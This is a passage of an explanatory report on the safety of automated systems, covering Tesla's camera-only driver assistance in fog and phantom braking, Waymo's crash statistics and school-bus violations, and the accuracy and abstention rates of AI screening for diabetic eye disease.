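If a stray reflection raises the radar's error to 12 metres but the software keeps the same weights, the combined error is 2.9 metres, worse than the camera alone. If instead fog raises the camera's error to 20 metres, the old weights give an error of 16 metres, while correct weights would give 3.9 metres. Radar is therefore most valuable in fog, but only if the software detects that the camera has become unreliable, so a car with radar needs a good monitor too.

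Radar is physically well suited to fog and dust because its waves, about 4 millimetres long, pass droplets and dust particles that scatter visible light. Lidar helps less in those conditions because it also uses light, but it works in darkness and handles glare better than a camera does. Musk conceded in the same messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would beat cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek replies that such radar is now widely available.

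Tesla also said in April 2025 that a form of image processing it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Ordinary processing compresses what the sensor records into a picture suited to human eyes and can lose detail in very bright or dark areas, so a network that receives the raw measurements could plausibly do better. But it can't recover detail from a pixel that has already reached its maximum. Tesla's claim also doesn't cover fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA did not know in March 2026 which cars had the updated warning software, and in July it asked Tesla for test results on photon counting.

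The agency also wants all the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. Electrek thinks the document almost certainly shows that radar catches what cameras miss, but the article's author hasn't seen it and is guessing from the title.

Cameras alone could be enough for a car that reliably won't drive in fog or dust. The nine crashes are evidence that Tesla's cars don't yet detect those conditions in time. Until they do, the case for a sensor that works in fog is stronger than the case for cameras alone.

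### Braking for shadows

A car can also brake for something that isn't there. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into "phantom braking" in 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead. Many said it happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 incidents, or one for every 27 cars, but no collisions. The agency closed the case in June 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said it had not ruled out a defect.

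This history partly supports each side of the sensor dispute. Complaints began to climb in late 2021, and some of Tesla's data matched the move away from radar, which counts against the claim that radar caused the false alarms. But Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, all without radar. Publicity pushed up the early numbers, and owners may have stopped reporting, so neither trend reliably measures how often the problem occurred.

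The falling numbers also don't show whether the cars missed more real obstacles. Developers can reduce needless braking by requiring stronger evidence of an obstacle before the car brakes, but it will then brake later or not at all for some real ones. NHTSA asked Tesla for the counts of misses and false alarms for every update since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility.

The right threshold depends on the harm from each error. If a needless response does harm F and a missed obstacle does harm M, the car should respond when the chance of an obstacle exceeds

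F / (F + M).

If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as harmful as a brief slowdown, the car should slow when the chance of a hazard reaches 0.1%. If a miss is only ten times as harmful as a full stop on a motorway, the car should wait to stop until the chance reaches 9%. The car can therefore ease off on weak evidence and brake hard only when the evidence is stronger.

Two deaths in October 2025 show the danger of stopping in a live motorway lane. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two 2020 Model 3s, one in Florida and one in Arizona, that were stationary in such lanes when other vehicles struck them from behind, killing both Tesla drivers. Tesla's reports list driver assistance as engaged in both cars. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, established this for the Arizona crash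 by matching it to a redacted filing. Tesla has kept its accounts of both crashes confidential. The cars may have stopped because of a false alarm, an unresponsive driver or something else, so the crashes can't count as examples of phantom braking.

### A driver who gets one second

Tesla's fallback is the driver, so a warning has to leave the driver enough time to look up, understand the situation and brake. At 60 mph a car covers 26.8 metres a second. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds before the brakes come on, the car travels 67 metres, and firm braking at 7 m/s² takes another 51 metres. A warning about a stationary car ahead must therefore come at least 4.4 seconds before the Tesla would reach it at that speed. With a three-second warning, the Tesla still hits the car at about 52 mph, and with a one-second warning it hits at the full 60 mph because the driver hasn't started braking.

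An attentive driver can see fog without an alert, and should take over. But the driver can't tell whether the software has lost track of the car in front, and people whose system has handled many foggy mornings come to expect that it will handle the next one. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

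Tesla's advertising probably adds to the confusion. The agency asked Tesla to justify 15 public statements, including the company's post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" to a user who asked about texting while using FSD, although a driver who is texting is the most likely to miss a yellow symbol with no chime.

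Alerting drivers earlier and more often also produces more false alerts. A monitor that checks the images once a second and wrongly flags 0.1% of clear ones produces 3.6 false alerts an hour, and drivers will learn to ignore the alerts. Tesla could require three flagged images in a row, but that would delay each alert by two seconds, or 54 metres at 60 mph.

A car can gain time by slowing down as its view gets shorter. Suppose fog limits reliable detection to 50 metres. If the software reacts in half a second and the car brakes at 7 m/s², the car can travel at up to about 52 mph and still stop within that distance. If a driver has to react instead and takes 2.5 seconds, the maximum falls to about 32 mph.

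## Waymo's crash record and the stopped school buses

Waymo's taxis have nobody in the driver's seat, so the company can't rely on an attentive driver as Tesla does. The cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026), and they operate only in parts of certain cities. There they crash far less often per mile than human drivers. Since autumn 2025, however, they have repeatedly and illegally driven past school buses stopped for children, even after Waymo updated its software to prevent it.

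### The record to June 2026

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about nine-tenths of them in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The company compares their crashes with an estimate of how often people crash on similar streets in the same cities. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US insurers, published its own comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The table gives crashes per million miles.

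| Type of crash | Source | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious enough to report to police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Any injury | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

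These rates describe the whole service, including the sensors, the maps, the planning software and the staff who respond to the cars' requests for guidance. They don't show how accurate the image classifiers are, or whether a car with only cameras could do as well.

### Counting human crashes

Many drivers don't report minor crashes, but Waymo had to report almost any contact to NHTSA until the rules changed in June 2025. A raw comparison would make Waymo look worse than it is. Waymo corrects for this by raising its estimate of human crashes, while Teoh and colleagues leave out Waymo's minor crashes.

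Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police records and government mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company that knows only its own cars' mileage has to compare itself with the per-vehicle rate. For the United States as a whole, counting vehicles instead of crashes raises the human rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.

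The company then adjusts the human injury rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the company divides the reported rate by 0.68 to estimate the full rate. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's would still be lower, by 74%.

Finally, Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs. If they drive the same number of miles in each, their average is 4. But a taxi fleet that drives 80% of its miles in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 crashes per million miles.

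Teoh and colleagues instead read the descriptions of 736 crashes reported by Waymo and other companies. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo car. Dividing 64 by 50 million miles gives the rate of 1.28 per million miles. This method depends on judgement, but the judgements fit other evidence. The reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes coded "yes" and only 16% of those coded "no".

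The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city. Weighting by location seems fairer in principle, but it makes the result depend on a model of local risk. Even when Waymo's own higher count of 0.67 is compared with the lower human figure of 1.27, its cars had about half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers.

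### Objections to the comparison

The average human crash rate includes crashes by drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. An attentive driver would be a harder standard, and Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than people's doesn't by itself make a service "safe". Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows their effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are right. A city deciding whether to allow the taxis needs the comparison with the average, but an engineer deciding whether a crash was avoidable has to ask what an attentive driver would have done.

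Waymo's cars are also often empty, which lowers the injury rate regardless of how well they drive. Of the 64 crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved a car with no one inside. But this can't explain the whole difference, since airbags deploy whether or not a car has passengers, and crashes with a deployed airbag were also 82% less frequent. Empty cars also don't explain why there were 7 injury crashes with pedestrians when 93 were expected.

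Waymo's cars also appear to be hit from behind less often per mile than human drivers, which counts against the suspicion that they brake so unexpectedly that others hit them. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that a Waymo had struck the car ahead twice and been struck from behind 13 times. Waymo's rate of being struck was 40% lower than that of human drivers, although with only 13 cases the data are just compatible with no difference. In Waymo's larger dataset, rear-end crashes of both kinds make up about half of its injury crashes. There were 88 of these rear-end crashes, compared with 169 expected from the human benchmark.

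Small numbers limit the Austin comparison more severely. In the institute's study, Waymo's crash rate there is slightly higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. A larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark (41% against 27% for people), which TechSpot calls unexpected. Teoh and colleagues warn against reading this as a weakness at night, because nobody has published how many miles either group drove in the dark.

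Neither comparison covers freeways or snow, so the results don't apply to either. The mileage figures come from Waymo itself, because no national rule requires companies to publish them. The other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### What mileage can prove

Deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles say little about them. Suppose a car has a fatal crash with probability p in each mile, and the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without one is

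(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If p is so high that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = 2.996, so with no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about

3/n.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States then had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 / 0.0000000109) to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Measuring the fleet's rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths (1.96² / 0.2²), or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars were safe by test driving alone before putting them into service.

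The institute's data allow the same calculation for the regions where Waymo drives. Companies reported no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, so the upper bound on its fatal crash rate is 3 / 50 million, or 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same regions were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's partly because it counts every driver in a crash. Waymo's record is therefore compatible with a fatal crash rate nearly three times the human one. Average human drivers would also have had about a one-in-three chance of driving those 50 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without one to show that its rate was below theirs.

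The 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 after one fatal crash, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. Over 271.3 million miles, the upper bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles with no fatal crashes, 1.7 with one and 2.3 with two. Two fatal crashes would therefore be enough to prevent Waymo from showing that its rate is below the human rate of 2.2, even though average drivers would have had about six over the same distance. The count includes crashes that the Waymo did nothing to cause, such as when a speeding driver hits it from behind.

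Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes separately and acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. Its figures imply about three crashes with a death or serious injury, compared with 58 expected at the human benchmark rate. That is strong evidence about severe crashes in general. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations can be run without waiting for deaths, but they cover only crashes that people cause, and a self-driving car may also crash in ways that people don't.

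### Every update is a new driver

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but a software update can change that rate. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions. It replies to critics that recent miles make up most of the total, that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, and that it tests each release separately before using it.

A single version's record can show whether it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not whether it has fewer deaths. In autumn 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A version in wide use for two months would cover roughly 17 million miles. Over that distance it would have about 64 injury crashes at the human rate and about 11 at Waymo's usual rate, so the company would soon notice if a new version crashed as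 often as an average person. But even if the version had no deaths in those 17 million miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be nearly 18 per 100 million miles, eight times the human rate.

Rare situations have the same problem, and miles may be the wrong unit for them. To show that a car illegally passes at most one stopped school bus in 1,000, a company needs 3,000 encounters with stopped buses and no violation. Miles driven without meeting a stopped bus don't count toward that total. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, sent in December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had encountered a stopped bus, but no public figure exists.

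### Atlanta and Austin

US school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. Many also extend a bar at the front, which makes children walk far enough ahead for the bus driver to see them. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus with all of these active. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, passing close to children getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report, and judged that similar incidents had probably already happened.

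Many of the later reports came from Austin. By late November its school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Austin fitted cameras to all 519 of its school buses in 2024, as School Transportation News reports, whereas Atlanta relied on people who happened to see a violation. The counts therefore don't show that the cars behaved worse in Austin, and other cities may have had violations that nobody recorded.

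Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which Waymo filed, describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then set off again too early. Waymo had programmed its cars not to block "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, in wide use from mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions sometimes led the software to treat a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the way.

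By this account, the cars recognised the buses, which contributed to the problem because the software then applied a rule about buses at the wrong moment, so better images of school buses in the training data would not have helped. Waymo changed the software so that remaining stopped for an active school bus takes precedence over clearing the way, and installed the update on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

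Waymo issued the recall quickly once its engineers had identified the cause, but it had not caught the fault before the release. The rule about priority vehicles already existed, and a change to a different component made it dangerous. A test of the new predictions alone could have shown an improvement. To catch the fault, Waymo would have had to test the complete software in encounters with stopped buses.

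Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, considers two possibilities in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. If the fault was new that autumn, Waymo drove its earlier miles with different software, and those miles did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses. If the fault was old, Waymo either failed to notice it or failed to act. Waymo's filing supports the first possibility. The rate of injury crashes has stayed low through many versions, so Koopman's argument doesn't overturn the overall crash record, but it does mean that the record can't show that the cars are safe in a situation that rarely produces a crash.

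### A remote worker answers "No"

On the morning of 12 January 2026, two months after the update, an empty Waymo in Austin met a school bus coming the other way with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance worker in Michigan. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

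When Waymo's software can't resolve a situation, it falls back on asking a remote worker. The worker supplies information that the software uses to plan its next move, but doesn't steer the car. Asking is a form of abstention, and abstaining was right in this case because the car had stopped, was in no danger, and had time to wait. The remote worker made the error by giving the wrong answer.

A human answer shouldn't always settle such a question. Suppose the car's own software gives a 90% chance that the signals are active, and remote workers answer correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

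(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

If passing an active bus is 100 times as harmful as waiting needlessly, the car should wait until the chance that the bus is active falls to about 1%. A second worker's independent "No" would lower it to 0.4%. But two people looking at the same unclear video may make the same mistake. Waiting for the stop arms to retract would be safer than getting a second opinion and usually takes less than a minute.

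The NTSB hasn't said how confident the software was, whether it should have needed to ask, what the worker saw or why the worker answered as they did. The software asked in daylight and clear weather, which suggests that it had some trouble recognising the lights and stop arms, or that it was designed to check with a person before passing any bus. NHTSA had asked Waymo about these points five weeks earlier, including when a remote worker may let a car proceed and how the software detects and classifies stopped buses.

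### Most incidents came after the fix

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 of the cars. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the last car received the update. The agency keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March.

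Most incidents came after the update, which shows that the problem continued but not whether it became less frequent, because the two periods differ in length. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months, and NHTSA's evaluation then continued for almost a year. Suppose the cars passed 10 stopped buses a month before the update and 2.5 a month during nine school months after it. The totals would be 20 before and about 22 after, although the monthly rate had fallen by 75%. The fleet also drove more miles in the later period.

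Austin's complaint that the violations continued in November is open to a similar doubt, because some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* dates at least five of the 19 violations to after 17 November. But the district's letter, as quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, counts those five from 5 November onward, when Waymo had only begun to install the update.

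Waymo's statement about citations is weak evidence too. A citation requires a camera or a police officer, and the months since March include the summer holidays. A better measure would be the monthly share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally, which Waymo could calculate from its own recordings.

The number of encounters is also needed to check claims about how the cars compare with people. The company said that the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman's rough estimate is that their record was perhaps ten times worse. The five drivers who passed the bus on 12 January show that people often break this law too.

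### Finding the component that failed

A self-driving car may pass a stopped school bus for several reasons, and each needs a different repair. The car may not detect the bus, or the bus's signals may be out of the sensors' view. The classifier may mistake the signals for something else. The software may predict other vehicles' movements wrongly or apply the wrong rule, or a remote worker may give the car a wrong answer.

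Engineers can separate these causes by replaying the recorded drive in simulation and correcting one component at a time. If the simulated car still passes the bus when given the correct category for every object, the classifier wasn't the cause, or wasn't the only one. If the car waits once the prediction is corrected, the prediction fault is worth repairing. More than one correction may prevent the violation on its own. In the Uber crash, for example, either steadier classification or better handling of past positions could have helped.

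Waymo first said of the Atlanta incident that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the car couldn't see the flashing lights or the stop sign. If so, no classifier could have recognised them. But the car had stopped beside a school bus with its front bar extended and children getting off, which was reason enough to wait. The recall filing lists an event on the same date in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded, but it is unclear from the filing whether this was the Atlanta incident.

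Two of Waymo's later recalls show how much the cause can vary. In May 2026 it recalled software that might slow the car but not stop it after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car detected the possible danger but responded badly. Another recall that year involved cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. NHTSA says the planned remedy includes software to detect when a car is in such a zone, so the fault was probably partly a failure to recognize the zones.

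Investigators haven't confirmed Waymo's explanation for the school bus incidents. It covers only the cars that started moving again because of faulty predictions. The 12 January incident had a different immediate cause, and NHTSA is still investigating what caused the other incidents since the update. Some of them may have been failures to recognise the signals.

### When the average hides a fault

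The school-bus violations don't affect Waymo's crash statistics, because none of them led to a collision. If each of the 25 violations that Austin and Atlanta documented had injured a child, Waymo's main figure, its rate of injury crashes, would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.76 per million miles, still 80% below the human benchmark. The rate of serious injuries would have changed more if all 25 injuries had been serious, from 95% below the human rate to about 50% below it.

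An average over all miles therefore can't show that a system is safe in each situation it meets, because failures in many rare situations wouldn't noticeably change the average. A company has to look for these failures directly, by counting violations and near misses in each situation. Waymo's own monitoring did find one of the early school-bus events without a citation. But NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report, and the Austin incidents were discovered mainly because the buses had cameras.

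Austin asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times until it had solved the problem, and Waymo refused. One argument for refusing is that, by Waymo's figures, there would be about three more injury crashes per million miles if people drove those miles themselves. But the company knew of a specific fault that put children at risk, and it could have reduced the risk without withdrawing the service. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars, or using online tools that track school buses to keep away from them. The cars could also have waited at every stopped school bus until it moved, which would have caused some delay.

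When Waymo learned about the problem in construction zones, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. A similar restriction around school buses would have affected only a few hours on school days, and Waymo's good record elsewhere did not justify omitting it.

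## Automated screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can become dangerous before the patient notices anything, and treatment works best when it starts early. Doctors therefore advise regular eye exams. But more than a third of American adults with diabetes don't have them as often as recommended, according to a 2026 review in the trade journal Retinal Physician.

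Automated screening moves the examination to an ordinary clinic. A nurse photographs the back of each eye, and software decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist or come back for the next routine screening. No doctor looks at the photographs first. Unlike a self-driving car approaching a school bus, the software has minutes to answer, and it can ask for another photograph or refer the patient to a specialist.

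### The first system cleared to decide alone

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. One part of IDx-DR checks the focus, exposure and framing of the photographs. Other parts look for particular signs of disease, such as small bleeds, and a final model combines their results into a yes-or-no answer.

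*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial at ten US primary care practices, which enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no known retinopathy. After four hours of training, staff who had never photographed an eye before took two pictures of each eye. IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept IDx from seeing the results until the end.

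Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes, along with optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the thickness of the retina. Three readers at a specialist centre graded the photographs. A patient counted as positive if they had "more than mild" retinopathy or had macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

The software found 173 of the 198 patients with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The published sensitivity was 87.2% and the specificity 90.7%, above the goals of 85% and 82.5%. The specificity was corrected because the team had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough positive cases. Most of the 25 patients the software missed had less urgent disease. It found all 16 patients with the most advanced form, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

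The software produced no result for 33 of 852 patients, or 3.9%, even after repeated attempts and drops to widen the pupils. Ten of those 33 had the disease, so a clinic can't treat an unreadable photograph as a sign of a healthy eye.

An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection. Some of the drop to 87% probably came from poorer photographs, but some came from a stricter test. In the laboratory study, experts had graded the same pictures that the software received, so disease outside the frame couldn't count as a miss. In the trial it could, because the readers' photographs covered more than twice the area. The 87% also compares well with earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale.

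### Approvals and use since 2018

IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, and the FDA has cleared two competitors, EyeArt in 2020 and later AEYE-DS. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union* (2026) counts 13 systems certified in Europe as of October 2025.

Newer systems need fewer photographs. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of AEYE-DS, which uses one picture per eye. Sensitivity was 92% to 93%, specificity was 89% to 94%, and the software could grade more than 99% of patients. Several of the authors work for AEYE-DS's maker, and they criticise IDx-DR for its lower sensitivity. But their largest trial had only about 57 patients with the disease, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 97%, which overlaps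 with IDx-DR's range of 82% to 91%. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes a successor to IDx-DR, which its maker tested with a handheld camera and one image per eye.

American clinics have been slow to adopt these systems. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), the maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. But a database of 107 million US patients contains only 3,440 billing records for such screenings from 2019 to 2023. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues estimate that the first two systems perform under 0.1% of US screenings.

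Approved products also differ widely in accuracy. Retinal Physician describes a comparison of eight European-approved systems on 201,438 routine screenings in London. Their sensitivity for disease that needs referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and they wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of the screenings that showed no retinopathy. England plans for human graders to check whatever the software flags, so a false alarm there takes up a grader's time. In a clinic without graders, it would send a healthy person to a specialist. In an earlier comparison of seven systems on US veterans, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%.

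### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists when Google began testing its system there in late 2018. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, whose reply could take up to ten weeks. Google's software could in principle return a result within ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics over eight months. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain quality, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Lighting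 matters because pupils narrow in a bright room, which leaves dark areas in the picture.

Under the original rules, a patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. That could mean losing a day's wages or, for someone without a car, making a long journey. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. The software ran on remote servers, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in two hours.

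The team then changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs together with the patient's medical records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The software still abstained as often, but each abstention burdened the patient much less.

Two years later, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported accuracy results for 7,651 patients at nine clinics. For disease that threatens sight, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the retina specialists who read the same images as a safety check. The software was therefore at least as accurate as the specialists, but *Retinal Physician* reports that it rejected between 8% and 39% of images. The rate probably depended on the clinic.

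Altogether, 31.5% of patients were referred for disease, an unreadable image or poor eyesight. If Thailand met its goal of screening 60% of its 4.5 million people with diabetes and referred that share, its 200 retina specialists would each receive about 4,250 patients a year (4.5 million × 0.6 × 0.315 / 200). Other eye doctors could see some of them, but needless referrals would still delay treatment for people who need it.

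### Six hundred thousand patients in India

Google's system has screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, measured its accuracy using one photograph from each of 4,537 randomly sampled patients at 45 sites. Three US ophthalmologists graded every photograph. For the two most severe stages of retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%.

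Only 3.7% of the readable photographs showed disease that severe. At that rate, 37 of every 1,000 patients have severe disease, and the software finds 36 of them. It also wrongly reports severe disease in about 35 of the other 963. Because severe disease is so uncommon, these errors mean that only about half of the software's "severe" answers are right.

The software graded the four severe cases it underrated as "moderate", which also leads to a referral, so it referred all 146 patients with severe disease. With no failures in 146 cases, the 3/n rule used for Waymo's fatal crashes gives an upper bound of about 2% on the true rate of missed referrals for severe disease. The software failed to refer 3.7% of a wider group that includes patients with macular oedema.

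These figures probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. Brant and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, left out photographs on which the three graders couldn't agree. The graders also saw only the photographs, so disease not visible in them couldn't count as a miss. This is a serious limitation for macular oedema. In the IDx-DR trial, expert readers looking at photographs recognised only 6 of the 19 cases that OCT scans revealed.

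| Study | Disease to detect | Sensitivity | Specificity | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abràmoff and colleagues, US | More than mild | 87.2% | 90.7% | 3.9% of patients |
| Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, largest trial | More than mild | 93% | 91% | Under 1% of patients |
| Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, Thailand | Threatens sight | 91.4% | 95.4% | 8% to 39% of images |
| Brant and colleagues, India | Severe | 97.0% | 96.4% | 20.9% of images |

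The last column matters as much as the others because sensitivity and specificity usually describe only the images that the software graded. *From validation to public health impact* (2026) cites an average sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89% across 34 real-world studies, and the same limitation applies to those figures. A developer can raise both by making the software reject more of the difficult images.

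In the Indian sample, the software rejected 947 photographs and found moderate or worse retinopathy in 674, so unreadable photographs led to more referrals than retinopathy did. The ophthalmologists could not grade 13.1% of the photographs either, which suggests that better software could remove some of the rejections but not most. The software rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger people, possibly because older people more often have cataracts or pupils that don't widen fully.

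Google has since licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand. A clinical trial listing on Veeva describes a separate Thai study of AI screening in 13 health districts, with about 34,500 patients.

### Choosing when to answer

Abstaining below a confidence threshold is called selective classification. Suppose the model gives each patient a score s between 0 and 1 for "disease". Its confidence is s if it answers "disease" and 1 − s if it answers "healthy". Two numbers describe the result:

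coverage = patients answered / all patients

selective error rate = wrong answers / patients answered.

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers the error rate if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If the model is poorly calibrated, as Tesla's model was in fog, far more errors can pass the threshold than the developers expect.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

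| Model's score for "disease" | Patients | With the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 779 | 4 |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.20 to 0.80 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 30 | 26 |
| 0.95 to 1 | 31 | 30 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the model gives a result for every patient except the 60 in the middle row. At 0.95, it gives a result only for those in the first and last rows.

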